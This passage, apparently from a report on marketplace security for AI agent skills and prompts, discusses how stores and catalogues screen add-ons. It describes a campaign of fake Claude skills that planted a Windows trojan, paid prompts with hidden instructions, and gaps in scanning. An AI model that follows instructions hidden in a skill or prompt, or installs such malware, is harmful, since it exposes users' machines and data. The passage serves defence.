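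The case for screening is that most users will never read a skill's files and couldn't judge a script if they did. A store can check an item once on behalf of thousands of people. Public scrutiny tends to come after the first victims, and `omnicogg` shows that it achieves little if nobody at the store acts on it. But reviewers can make mistakes. A maintainer reviewed AIR's landing page skill before accepting it, and approval by a respected project made the skill more convincing.

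Someone also has to pay for screening. ClawHub scans everything for free, but Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic scans add-ons for malicious code only for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic opened its marketplace of Claude add-ons to small companies in February and began the scans in August. The Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, so a company with ten staff would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people. Limiting the scans this way is a poor way to save money, because small companies are the least likely to employ anyone who can review code.

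The best arrangement is probably for stores to let anyone publish but restrict what they promote. Even an unknown author could upload an item and share its address immediately, but the item would appear in search results, in rankings and on the homepage only after a review or a period without problems. An attacker would lose the store's help in finding victims, which ClawHavoc and the fake download counts depended on.

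This works less well for paid prompt marketplaces, where reviewers may be the only people who read a prompt's full text before its first sale, and so have to do the checking that outsiders do on ClawHub. They could read each prompt for instructions its title doesn't explain, and run it with invented personal data and several inputs of their own. They already run every prompt once to check the output, so the extra work would be modest.

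### Catalogues that only link to GitHub

A catalogue that doesn't hold the files has less control. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that an attacker had published fake copies of popular coding skills since July. The original account was gone, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies that GitHub users make of a repository), and 20 belonged to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered with a stolen token. One of the skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security scans, as Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reported.

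Such a catalogue can't delete any of these repositories, but it has several other options:

- It can link to the exact commit that it scanned, and scan again before it links to a newer one. This prevents an author from changing a skill after the scan.
- If it supplies the installation program, it can make the program refuse withdrawn skills and warn people who already have one.
- It can search its listings for copies of a known malicious file and remove them all together. Removing only the original would have left hundreds of copies in this campaign.
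- It can report the repositories to GitHub, and contact developers whose projects an attacker has altered. Those developers need to cancel the stolen token, or the attacker can put the malware back.

A catalogue could also store its own copy of each skill and install only from that. This would give it the same control over new installations as ClawHub, but it would also have to store and scan the files and handle disputes, as ClawHub does. Some licences may not allow redistribution. For a large catalogue, a reasonable compromise is to keep copies of the few hundred most popular skills and clearly mark the rest as links to files it doesn't control.
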